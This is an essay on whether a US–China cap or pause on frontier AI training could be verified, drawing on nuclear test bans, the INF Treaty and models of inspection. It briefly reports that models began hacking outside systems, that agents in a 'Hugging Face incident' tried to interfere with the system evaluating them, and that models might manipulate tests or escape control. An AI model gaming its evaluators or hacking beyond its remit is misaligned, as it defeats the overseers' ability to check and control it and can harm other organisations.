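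According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the United States and Britain offered in August 1962 either a ban on all nuclear tests with inspections or a ban without inspections that excluded underground tests. The Arms Control Association says Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on 2 July 1963, and the countries settled on the narrower ban. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says they agreed that their existing systems could monitor it.

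The signatories of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty mostly kept it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no clear violations of any test ban, although underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the 1963 treaty also forbids. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development, and EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased afterwards. China refused to sign, exploded its first bomb in 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France, a democracy, also refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974.

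The Soviet record here counts against premise 1, at least for limits that a rival can check from outside. It also shows the drawback of a treaty that leaves some activities unrestricted. An AI agreement on the same pattern would limit the training runs that satellites can reveal but would not cover small runs or research on algorithms. Governments might well comply, but their developers would put more effort into whatever the agreement did not cover.

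### The Threshold Test Ban: a cap and a false alarm

A cap on training compute most resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not approve it for 16 years, but both governments said they would observe the limit in the meantime.

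The Reagan administration concluded that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the test ban treaty. Opponents of the treaty used such findings against it, as in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). But American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, and *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that they had not properly corrected for geology. The hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the waves than the colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size.

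Seismologists relate the two quantities with a formula of roughly this form:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield),

where a depends on the ground. Suppose a is 0.3 higher at the Soviet site and an analyst uses the Nevada value. The estimate will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons will look like an illegal one of about 380.

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance with the 150-kiloton limit. Each estimate had a margin of error, so this didn't prove that every test was below the limit. The same year, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. They calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a buried cable, which avoided most of the uncertainty about distant rock. The two presidents signed new verification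 rules on 1 June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments for this.

The Soviet Union therefore seems to have obeyed a numerical cap for 16 years, with no inspectors on its territory for most of that time. The 150-kiloton cap was easier to obey because it allowed most of the testing either side wanted to do, whereas a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid what Chinese and American companies most want to do.

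The false alarm may be the more useful lesson. An analyst who estimates the size of a training run from a building's electricity use has to guess how efficient the chips are. An error of the same size would make a legal run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP look like 1.25 × 10²⁴, above the cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty. If Washington responded by restarting its training, the error would have ended an agreement that both sides were keeping. Premise 2 is about missed violations, but an agreement also needs a way to clear a party that is wrongly suspected.

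### The INF Treaty: inspections and a later violation

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991 and used extensive on-site inspections for the first time. Inspectors watched the destruction and were permanently stationed outside a missile factory in each country. They carried radiation detectors that could distinguish types of missile by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

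These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (Equipo Nizkor, 2019) reproduces the American withdrawal statement, which dates Russia's violation to "at least the mid-2000s". Russia developed and eventually deployed a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. The State Department first accused Russia of the violation in its July 2014 compliance report and repeated the accusation each year. Russian officials denied the accusations, and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, rated one denial false.

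In October 2018 Trump said he would withdraw the United States from the INF Treaty. The Arms Control Association judged in *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* that neither the American nor the Russian government then made a serious effort to save it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the United States gave notice in February 2019, Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August. China had never joined and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned, which gave some American officials another reason to leave.

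Supporters of premise 1 can fairly cite this case, since an authoritarian government broke a treaty it had kept for years. The evidence on premise 2 is mixed. As far as anyone knows, Russia began cheating after inspections had ended, and American intelligence still found out. But about nine years passed between the start of the violation and the public accusation, and five more before the United States left the treaty. Some of that time was spent gathering evidence and some on diplomacy. The delay was tolerable because a few battalions of cruise missiles did not change the nuclear balance. But China is perhaps nine months behind in AI, so even a two-year delay could be too long.

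The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that US officials tend to avoid calling out violations because they want to protect the negotiating process. Better sensors would not fix that. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by specifying in advance what counts as a serious breach and what happens next, though a president might still hesitate to act.

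In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. A hidden data centre with 100,000 chips would be more like that radar than like a mobile missile, which is much harder to spot by satellite.

### Why arms control is rare

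Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why countries so seldom limit their weapons, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But such inspections can leave the country vulnerable, since someone who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other easier to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

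Their model shows when this happens. Suppose a secret weapons project has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period, and that inspectors have a chance τ of discovering it if it hasn't yet succeeded. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a country will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k,

where S is what it would lose if the agreement ended, G is what the weapon would gain it and k is the cost of the project. With λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of discovery. If the weapon is worth twice as much, they need an 89 percent chance.

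That is the minimum level of inspection, and the risk of exposure sets a maximum. If inspections good enough to find more than 60 percent of projects would also show an enemy where to strike, the two countries could ban the first weapon but not the second. More decisive weapons are harder to control by treaty, so superintelligence would be hard to control this way if it is as decisive as some people expect.

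In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempted or untrustworthy the parties were. By this account, the bad character of an authoritarian government is not enough to rule out a deal.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because civilian planes and factories were too easy to convert to military use and inspections would have revealed military weaknesses. British officials, for example, feared inspectors would see how badly prepared Britain was.

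Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its programmes for making weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A Chinese refusal to open a data centre could be just as misleading.

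The INF negotiations show how governments can work around the problem. American officials first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They settled for permanent monitoring of one factory, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but revealed little about the permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations and judged the risk acceptable.

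### Inspecting a data centre

A data centre full of AI chips, like a missile silo, is large and easy to recognise, but the same machines might serve customers, train a new model and analyse intelligence. Daley warns that an inspector checking whether a training run exceeded a cap could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

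Inspections could expose a lot that the United States and China want to keep secret. American labs want to protect their algorithms, and some labs work for the military. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the problem is worse in China, because inspections do more harm to a government that keeps most of its affairs secret and runs the sites itself. Inspecting a data centre that supports the police could reveal whom the Communist Party watches and how. China might therefore refuse inspections even if it were complying with the agreement.

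An equivalent of the INF sensor would report only whether a training run had crossed the limit. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what each monitoring device collected, kept and passed on, but says nobody has yet shown that this could work against a hostile state. He also expects that better AI analysis would catch more violations but extract more secrets from harmless-looking records, including old ones. Governments would then hand over less data, their rivals would be less sure of their compliance, and domestic critics would demand more intrusive inspections.

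Coe and Vaynman suggest having a neutral third party inspect everything and report only violations. Each side would have to believe that the other had not planted spies on the inspection team, which Iraq had good reason to doubt in the 1990s, when US intelligence used UN weapons inspections to spy on it.

A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of another, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes similar inspections. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no challenge inspection has ever taken place under the convention. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining the convention in 2013.

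### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

The case for the comparison rests mainly on chips. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on tracking enriched uranium and plutonium, the hardest part of a bomb to get, and training a frontier model similarly requires advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers. Baker reviewed the record of nuclear inspections with this parallel in mind and found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, such as those for the INF Treaty and the later START agreements on long-range weapons.

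Weaker inspection systems have missed violations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which most of the world's dictatorships have joined, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and nearly all have kept the promise. But inspectors used to concentrate on the sites that governments declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb at such secret sites before 1991, and governments then gave inspectors more power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the same weakness in AI agreements.

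Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be about as hard as work nuclear inspectors have already done. The preparation would include a modest early system that governments could expand, as the superpowers did when they inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But his conclusion covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, and he wrote it in 2023, when fewer people worried about small runs or about what existing models could do.

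Limits on AI would be harder to verify and define than limits on nuclear weapons. Uranium gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, while a smuggled chip looks like any other electronics. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but they can't be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model. A warhead is also a more natural unit to count than an arithmetic operation. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974, but within a year or two better algorithms would let developers build more capable models under the same compute cap.

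Ownership also matters, because governments built nuclear weapons and could decide to stop, while private companies with customers and shareholders build frontier models. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, worries that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She quotes a Foreign Affairs essay by nuclear specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who say that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

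Panda still thinks nuclear inspections offer lessons for AI. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), he and James McKeon write that AI researchers often confuse checking that a country's civilian industry isn't secretly making weapons with checking that two rivals are keeping a deal with each other. A limit on frontier training would need both kinds of checks, because most of the chips belong to civilian companies and the main parties are rivals. They add that the biggest obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI.

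In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and defends the comparison, arguing that failures are instructive too. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, saw this as a way to preserve the American lead and refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, conclude that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Chinese officials have made much the same complaint about Amodei's version of pacing. According to the same study, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb.

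Some specialists would copy only the less intrusive parts of arms control. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, describes reporting requirements and agreed triggers for action as more feasible for AI than deep access to systems and training data. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more optimistic assessment of data centres, where special-purpose monitoring hardware might work, but describes severe political obstacles to regulating AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

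Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. It attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, neither of which had much to do with whether inspectors could count warheads.

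## Whether weak enforcement justifies leaving limits out of agreements

Between September and November 2026, the Trump administration reached several understandings about AI, most with China and one with American companies. None is known to include a pause or a cap. Leaving limits out may have been prudent if an unenforced limit would have held back only the United States, or it may be the agreements' main failing. Nobody involved has publicly explained why they contain no limits.

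### What the autumn agreements contain

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a channel for reporting AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators left chip export controls out of it and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Xi's state visit that month produced the channel and a date for the next round of talks.

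Within a week both governments had announced the channel. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and meet again by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this text alongside the Chinese State Council's version, which is almost the same but refers to AI where the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's new name for all artificial intelligence. Neither passage requires either country to build, test or stop anything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the two governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain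 Unclear* (2026).

Trump played down even this much cooperation. On 26 September, the day Beijing confirmed the dialogue, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. But he also said the United States already worked with Xi's government "in so many ways", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report.

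That same day, 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of a page of terms and a page of signatures. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four things that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

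1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord acknowledges that laws might eventually be sensible, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company could follow all four points and still train models as fast as its chips allowed.

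In November, Bessent said the dialogue with China would also cover how to keep humans in charge of advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi were both in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the Chinese account, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

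Bessent described a more definite outcome, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no such agreement appeared in any written statement released after the talks.

### Did anyone discuss a limit?

On 10 September the Center for American Progress published its proposal that the US and Chinese governments explore pacing at that month's talks, and Amodei's essay followed two days later. But neither government's published account of the September or November talks mentions a pause or a cap. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which covers the September summit, doesn't mention either one and reports that there were no major breakthroughs.

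The leaders may have discussed limits in private. Trump said that he and Xi had talked about AI, and Bessent's remark about military decisions suggests that not everything was written down. But there is no public evidence that negotiators considered a cap and dropped it because they couldn't enforce it. Trump's stated reason for not working with China was that America was ahead. Weak enforcement may be a good reason to leave limits out, but it isn't known to be why these agreements have none.

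### The case for leaving limits out

A limit that nobody checks mainly restrains whoever would have kept it anyway. Critics expect that to be the United States, where a company that cheated would have to fear the courts and the press. Suppose the United States and China promise to pause for a year, without inspections, and a secret project in either country could advance at half the normal speed. That project would gain six months on a rival that kept its word. If the chance of cheating is 40 percent for China and 5 percent for the United States, China's expected gain from cheating is 2.4 months, eight times the American gain of about nine days.

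Chinese officials might well reverse the two probabilities, and then neither government would sign. The argument also assumes that Washington can't check compliance without China's help, but it can use satellites and spies to check for very large training runs. Even without inspections, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be partly checked, while a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would depend almost entirely on trust.

Officials might also mistake a lack of bad news for good news. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China is cheating, and its intelligence agencies would catch a cheat only 10 percent of the time in a given year. If a year passes without a discovery, the chance that China is cheating has fallen only to 18 percent:

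(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

If inspectors would catch a cheat 80 percent of the time, a year with no violations found would lower the estimated chance of cheating to about 5 percent. Under weak inspection, such a year gives officials very little evidence of compliance, but a president could easily present it as success, and Congress could easily spend less on watching China or protecting the labs. The current administration would probably resist this mistake because it trusts Beijing so little, but a later one might not.

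The other worry is that asking for a limit could prevent a smaller deal that would have worked. The incident channel was announced less than a week after Bessent proposed it, perhaps because it left out chips and inspections. Experts interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on crisis management despite the rivalry and American accusations of theft. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. A demand for a cap could have delayed such talks.

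Suppose the channel had an 80 percent chance of agreement by itself, but only a 30 percent chance if American negotiators insisted on a cap as well. If the channel is worth C and the cap is worth L, insisting makes sense only if

0.3 × (C + L) > 0.8 × C,

which means the cap must be worth at least 1.7 times as much as the channel. An advocate who thinks a cap might prevent human extinction will say that it is worth far more than that. But if nobody can check the cap and China would probably break it, L could be close to zero, or negative.

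Negotiators can often avoid this choice by holding separate talks. Governments left chemical weapons out of the 1972 ban on biological weapons and banned them two decades later in a treaty with inspections. If including a cap might prevent a modest deal, that is a reason to leave it out of that deal, but a poor reason to refuse to discuss it elsewhere.

A cap could also make the incident channel less useful. If a Chinese model trained above the limit broke out of its test environment, warning Washington would mean admitting the violation. An agreement with both a cap and a channel would need to offer some protection for honest reports, as American aviation does. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator.

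### The case for putting limits in

Few governments or companies will pay for tools to check compliance with a rule that nobody plans to adopt. Leicht and Singer describe such tools as essential to pacing, because they would let companies and countries prove what they claim. If officials refuse to consider limits until the tools exist, they will probably get neither the tools nor the limits.

The history of nuclear testing supports a moderate version of this argument. The United States started a large research programme on detecting underground explosions around 1960, while it was still negotiating a test ban. The prospect of a limit was enough to create demand for verification research. An agreement could therefore encourage AI verification without containing a cap, for example by committing both governments to develop and test a register of chips.

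The 2026 talks go only a little way towards that. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. This could help them agree on what counts as dangerous, but testing a model's hacking ability won't reveal a hidden data centre. Secure monitoring chips are still years away. If officials who say that a cap can't be enforced also decline to fund the tools for enforcing it, their claim could still be true in 2031.

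A limit can also be conditional. Each country could promise restraint for three months at a time and renew the promise only if the other had opened the agreed sites. Suppose China refused to open them in the first three months while running a secret project at half speed, and the United States then needed another three months to restart its own training. Over those six months, China would gain three months on a US lead of perhaps nine.

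Requiring renewal would also usefully shift the burden of proof to China. Under most treaties, a government that suspects cheating has to make an accusation and defend it, which took American officials about nine years in the case of Russia's banned missile. If the limit lapsed automatically, China would have to supply evidence of compliance to keep it in force, and an American president who wanted to avoid a quarrel could let it expire.

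A country can open every declared site to inspectors and still run a hidden one. The limit would then be renewed every three months while the secret project continued, and the United States could lose far more than three months. Renewal protects the United States against a partner that openly refuses inspections, but much less against one that hides its violations well. A dispute over Taiwan or trade might also end the limit at any renewal date, which would bother safety advocates more than people who distrust China.

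Another reason to write down a limit is that it defines what counts as a violation. If a Chinese company trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP tomorrow, it would not be breaking any promise to the United States. American diplomats could complain, but they would find it harder to persuade the Netherlands or South Korea to cut off chipmaking equipment or memory over something China had never agreed not to do. A Chinese engineer worried about the project would also have no violation to report.

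Xi's 2015 promise about commercial hacking, for example, later allowed American officials to say that China had broken its word as well as stolen secrets. That gave them a stronger complaint, but it didn't end the hacking. A clear threshold is probably most useful when the agreement also says what will happen to a country that crosses it. The threshold can also protect an innocent country, which can show that it stayed below a definite figure.

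### Unverified promises Washington already accepts

The administration's own agreements lack reliable checks, which seems inconsistent with the argument that a limit is worthless without them. The White House accord relies on companies to control themselves. Under the terms Mascellino lists, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the company doesn't have to tell the government or the public what they find. The United States also can't confirm that Beijing reports every serious incident. It would be even harder to confirm that a Chinese officer has a real say in a decision made with AI, since that might depend on a setting in secret software.

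Defenders of the administration have a good reply, which is that these promises cost little if somebody breaks them. Suppose a promise is worth B to the United States if the other party keeps it, and relying on it costs C if the other party doesn't. If q is again the chance of undetected cheating, the promise is worth relying on when

q < B / (B + C).

The United States would lose almost nothing if Beijing ignored the incident channel. If Beijing kept quiet about an accident, Washington would know no less than it would have known without a channel. The channel is therefore worth having even if Beijing is very likely to ignore it. For a long pause, the US loss from undetected cheating might be twice the gain from compliance, and the United States should then accept no more than a one-in-three chance of such cheating.

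| Promise | Who could tell if it were broken | What relying on it could cost the United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies will run controls and audits | The companies' auditors and boards | Stronger laws that Congress might otherwise have passed |
| China will report serious AI incidents | Often nobody outside China | Very little |
| China will keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Almost nobody outside China's armed forces | Little, unless American forces accept slower decisions than Chinese ones |
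| China will stop frontier training for a year | Satellites and spies, for large sites | Several months of its lead |

The reply is convincing for the incident channel but less so for the military promise. Bessent hasn't said whether American commanders would have kept humans involved without the promise. If they would have, they lose nothing by it, but it doesn't change much either. If they would have handed some decisions to faster machines, they are giving up an advantage in exchange for an unwritten promise from China. An official who accepts that exchange can't also hold that the United States should never give up an advantage for a promise it can't check.

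It is weaker still for the accord. A company that breaks its promise by neglecting its controls could do serious harm, such as releasing a dangerous model or letting its agents attack other organisations. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The government can still pass a law later, but officials who think the problem is solved may see no need for one. Sacks's statement already tended toward that view. Opponents of treaties are here giving the same false assurance that critics expect from a treaty without compliance checks.

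In Leicht and Singer's article, Leicht says the government would eventually need to put an industry agreement on pacing into law so that no company could drop out. He thinks that if even one major developer did, the danger would be almost as great as before. On that view, Washington needs to enforce limits at home for much the same reason that it would need to verify compliance abroad.

The charge of inconsistency is partly right. The administration has no general rule against promises it can't verify, and such a rule would be foolish. It can reasonably demand more proof before making a more burdensome promise. But it would then have to say how burdensome a particular limit would be, and that depends on how the limit is written.

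### Four ways to write an agreement

| Design | What someone has to verify | When the United States gives something up | Is weak enforcement a decisive objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Nothing | Never | No, because there is nothing to enforce |
| A declared limit with no inspections | Nothing formally, though intelligence agencies would try | At once | Yes, if the limit is strict or long |
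| A limit that starts once checks work | That inspectors can find the violations that matter | After the checks have passed a trial | No |
| A limit triggered by warning signs | That a sign has appeared, and that the agreed work has then slowed | When a sign appears | Only if the signs are invisible from outside |

The United States and China have so far chosen, at least formally, to have no agreed limit on frontier AI. This option needs no inspectors and has no rules to break, but it doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of AI or stop China from openly overtaking the United States. Anyone who prefers it therefore needs an argument about how large the risk of losing control is. The difficulty of enforcing the alternatives would be enough to justify it only if all of them depended on unchecked promises.

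The critics are mostly right about a declared limit with no inspections. If the United States stopped frontier training for several years on China's promise to do the same, it would risk its lead and have little chance of noticing a small or well-hidden violation in time. Weak enforcement should be reason enough to reject such a limit, unless one thinks racing is so dangerous that being cheated would be no worse.

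Weak enforcement does not rule out every limit. A rival that cheated at full speed during a two-month pause could cut the US lead by at most two months. A cap far above any training run that either country plans would not constrain either one yet, and it would settle the units and wording for later limits. These limits are safe to sign because they restrict so little, so they also wouldn't reduce the danger by much, though they might be useful as practice.

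The two countries could sign a cap now but keep training until inspections had passed an agreed trial, and only then begin to observe it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty works roughly this way, with negotiation and test inspections before it takes effect. The objection that a treaty would force America to stop while China cheats in an uninspected country therefore doesn't apply to this kind of agreement.

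The two governments would have to define success in advance, or either could change the standard whenever it wanted to delay. One possible trial would be to hide clusters of chips and count how many the inspectors found. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a 40 percent chance of being caught was enough to deter a rival. Inspectors with a 40 percent chance of finding each cluster would find four in a row less than 3 percent of the time (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026), so four straight successes would be fairly strong evidence that their detection rate was higher than 40 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was above 70 percent would take nine straight successes, and showing that it was above 90 percent would take 29.

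A government could rig a trial by hiding its test clusters badly if it wanted the cap to start, or better than any real project could if it wanted to avoid the cap. Finding clusters on an American army base would also be weak evidence that inspectors could find them in western China. The inspectors would need to run some trials with clusters hidden by a third country, and negotiators would still have to judge how well the results applied to real inspections.

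Safety advocates object instead that the danger may arrive before the more sophisticated monitoring tools do. The parties could reduce the delay by starting with inspectors, seals and cameras at large declared sites and adding better tools later, but that would support only a loose cap at first. Both countries might also rush to finish large training runs before the cap began, so the agreement would have to count existing models or set a date after which new ones fell under it.

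These are real problems, but weak enforcement isn't a decisive objection to this design, because the United States wouldn't give up any training until the checks had passed. An official whose only worry is Chinese cheating should be willing to negotiate on these terms, though one who wants America to pull further ahead would still refuse.

**A limit triggered by warning signs.** Wagman would leave the general speed of AI development alone and negotiate "when to brake". Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on signs that dangerous capabilities were approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow down or pause before anyone reached those capabilities. Wagman suggests five kinds of sign:

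- AI systems take over AI research at a rapidly growing rate.
- Models make increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate the tests that people give them.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities.
- A developer's use of computing power rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt methods that make it much harder for people to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing.

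A limit that applied only to AI systems close to copying themselves and escaping control would appeal to both governments. They disagree about censorship, surveillance and military AI, but neither benefits from a system that escapes control. Such a limit would also restrict companies less than a general cap, since they could otherwise carry on as before. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that a country does better by complying.

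But it may need more intrusive inspection than a cap. Outsiders can estimate a country's computing power and test the models its companies release. Only someone inside a lab, or with access to its records, could reliably see how much research its AI systems were doing, how its unreleased models behaved in tests, or whether its developers could still follow what those models were doing. Embedded evaluators could check all three, but China and the United States would each have to admit evaluators the other trusted.

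If an agreement requires a slowdown when warning signs appear, companies have a reason not to look for them. A lab that expected bad results could test its models less, or train them to pass the tests specified in the agreement. The agreement would therefore need to require a minimum amount of testing and keep some tests secret from developers.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether a warning sign in one country should slow both. If it slowed only the country where it appeared, the leader would usually hit it first and lose ground, which neither Trump nor an American company would accept. If it slowed both, the leader would keep more of its lead, but a country could stop its rival's labs by reporting a warning sign of its own, and would be tempted to if it was about to fall behind.

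The hardest choice may be where to set the thresholds, because some of the signs have arguably appeared already. Claude models write most of Anthropic's new code, and Wagman notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If those signs count, the brake would apply on the first day, and the proposal would amount to an immediate pause. Much higher thresholds might leave only a few months between the sign and the danger. Leaders might be most tempted to cheat in those months, since an AI system that speeds up research would multiply the gains from a secret project. They might also be most afraid of losing control then, and nobody knows whether that fear would outweigh the temptation.

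Penalties for cheating could be modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Wagman used to chair its risk group. The task force's members, who include the United States and China, assess one another's systems and publicly list countries that fall short. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier, which gives their governments a reason to improve even if nobody trusts them. An AI version might restrict access to chips or cloud computing. It would probably be better at judging a country's laws and declared labs than at finding a military project the country denied having.

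Weak enforcement is therefore a serious objection to a trigger that depends on what happens inside secret labs, but a much less serious one to a trigger based on computing power or the abilities of released models. The two governments could begin with the latter kind of trigger and use the incident channel to report when they are met, but they would first have to agree on which incidents count.
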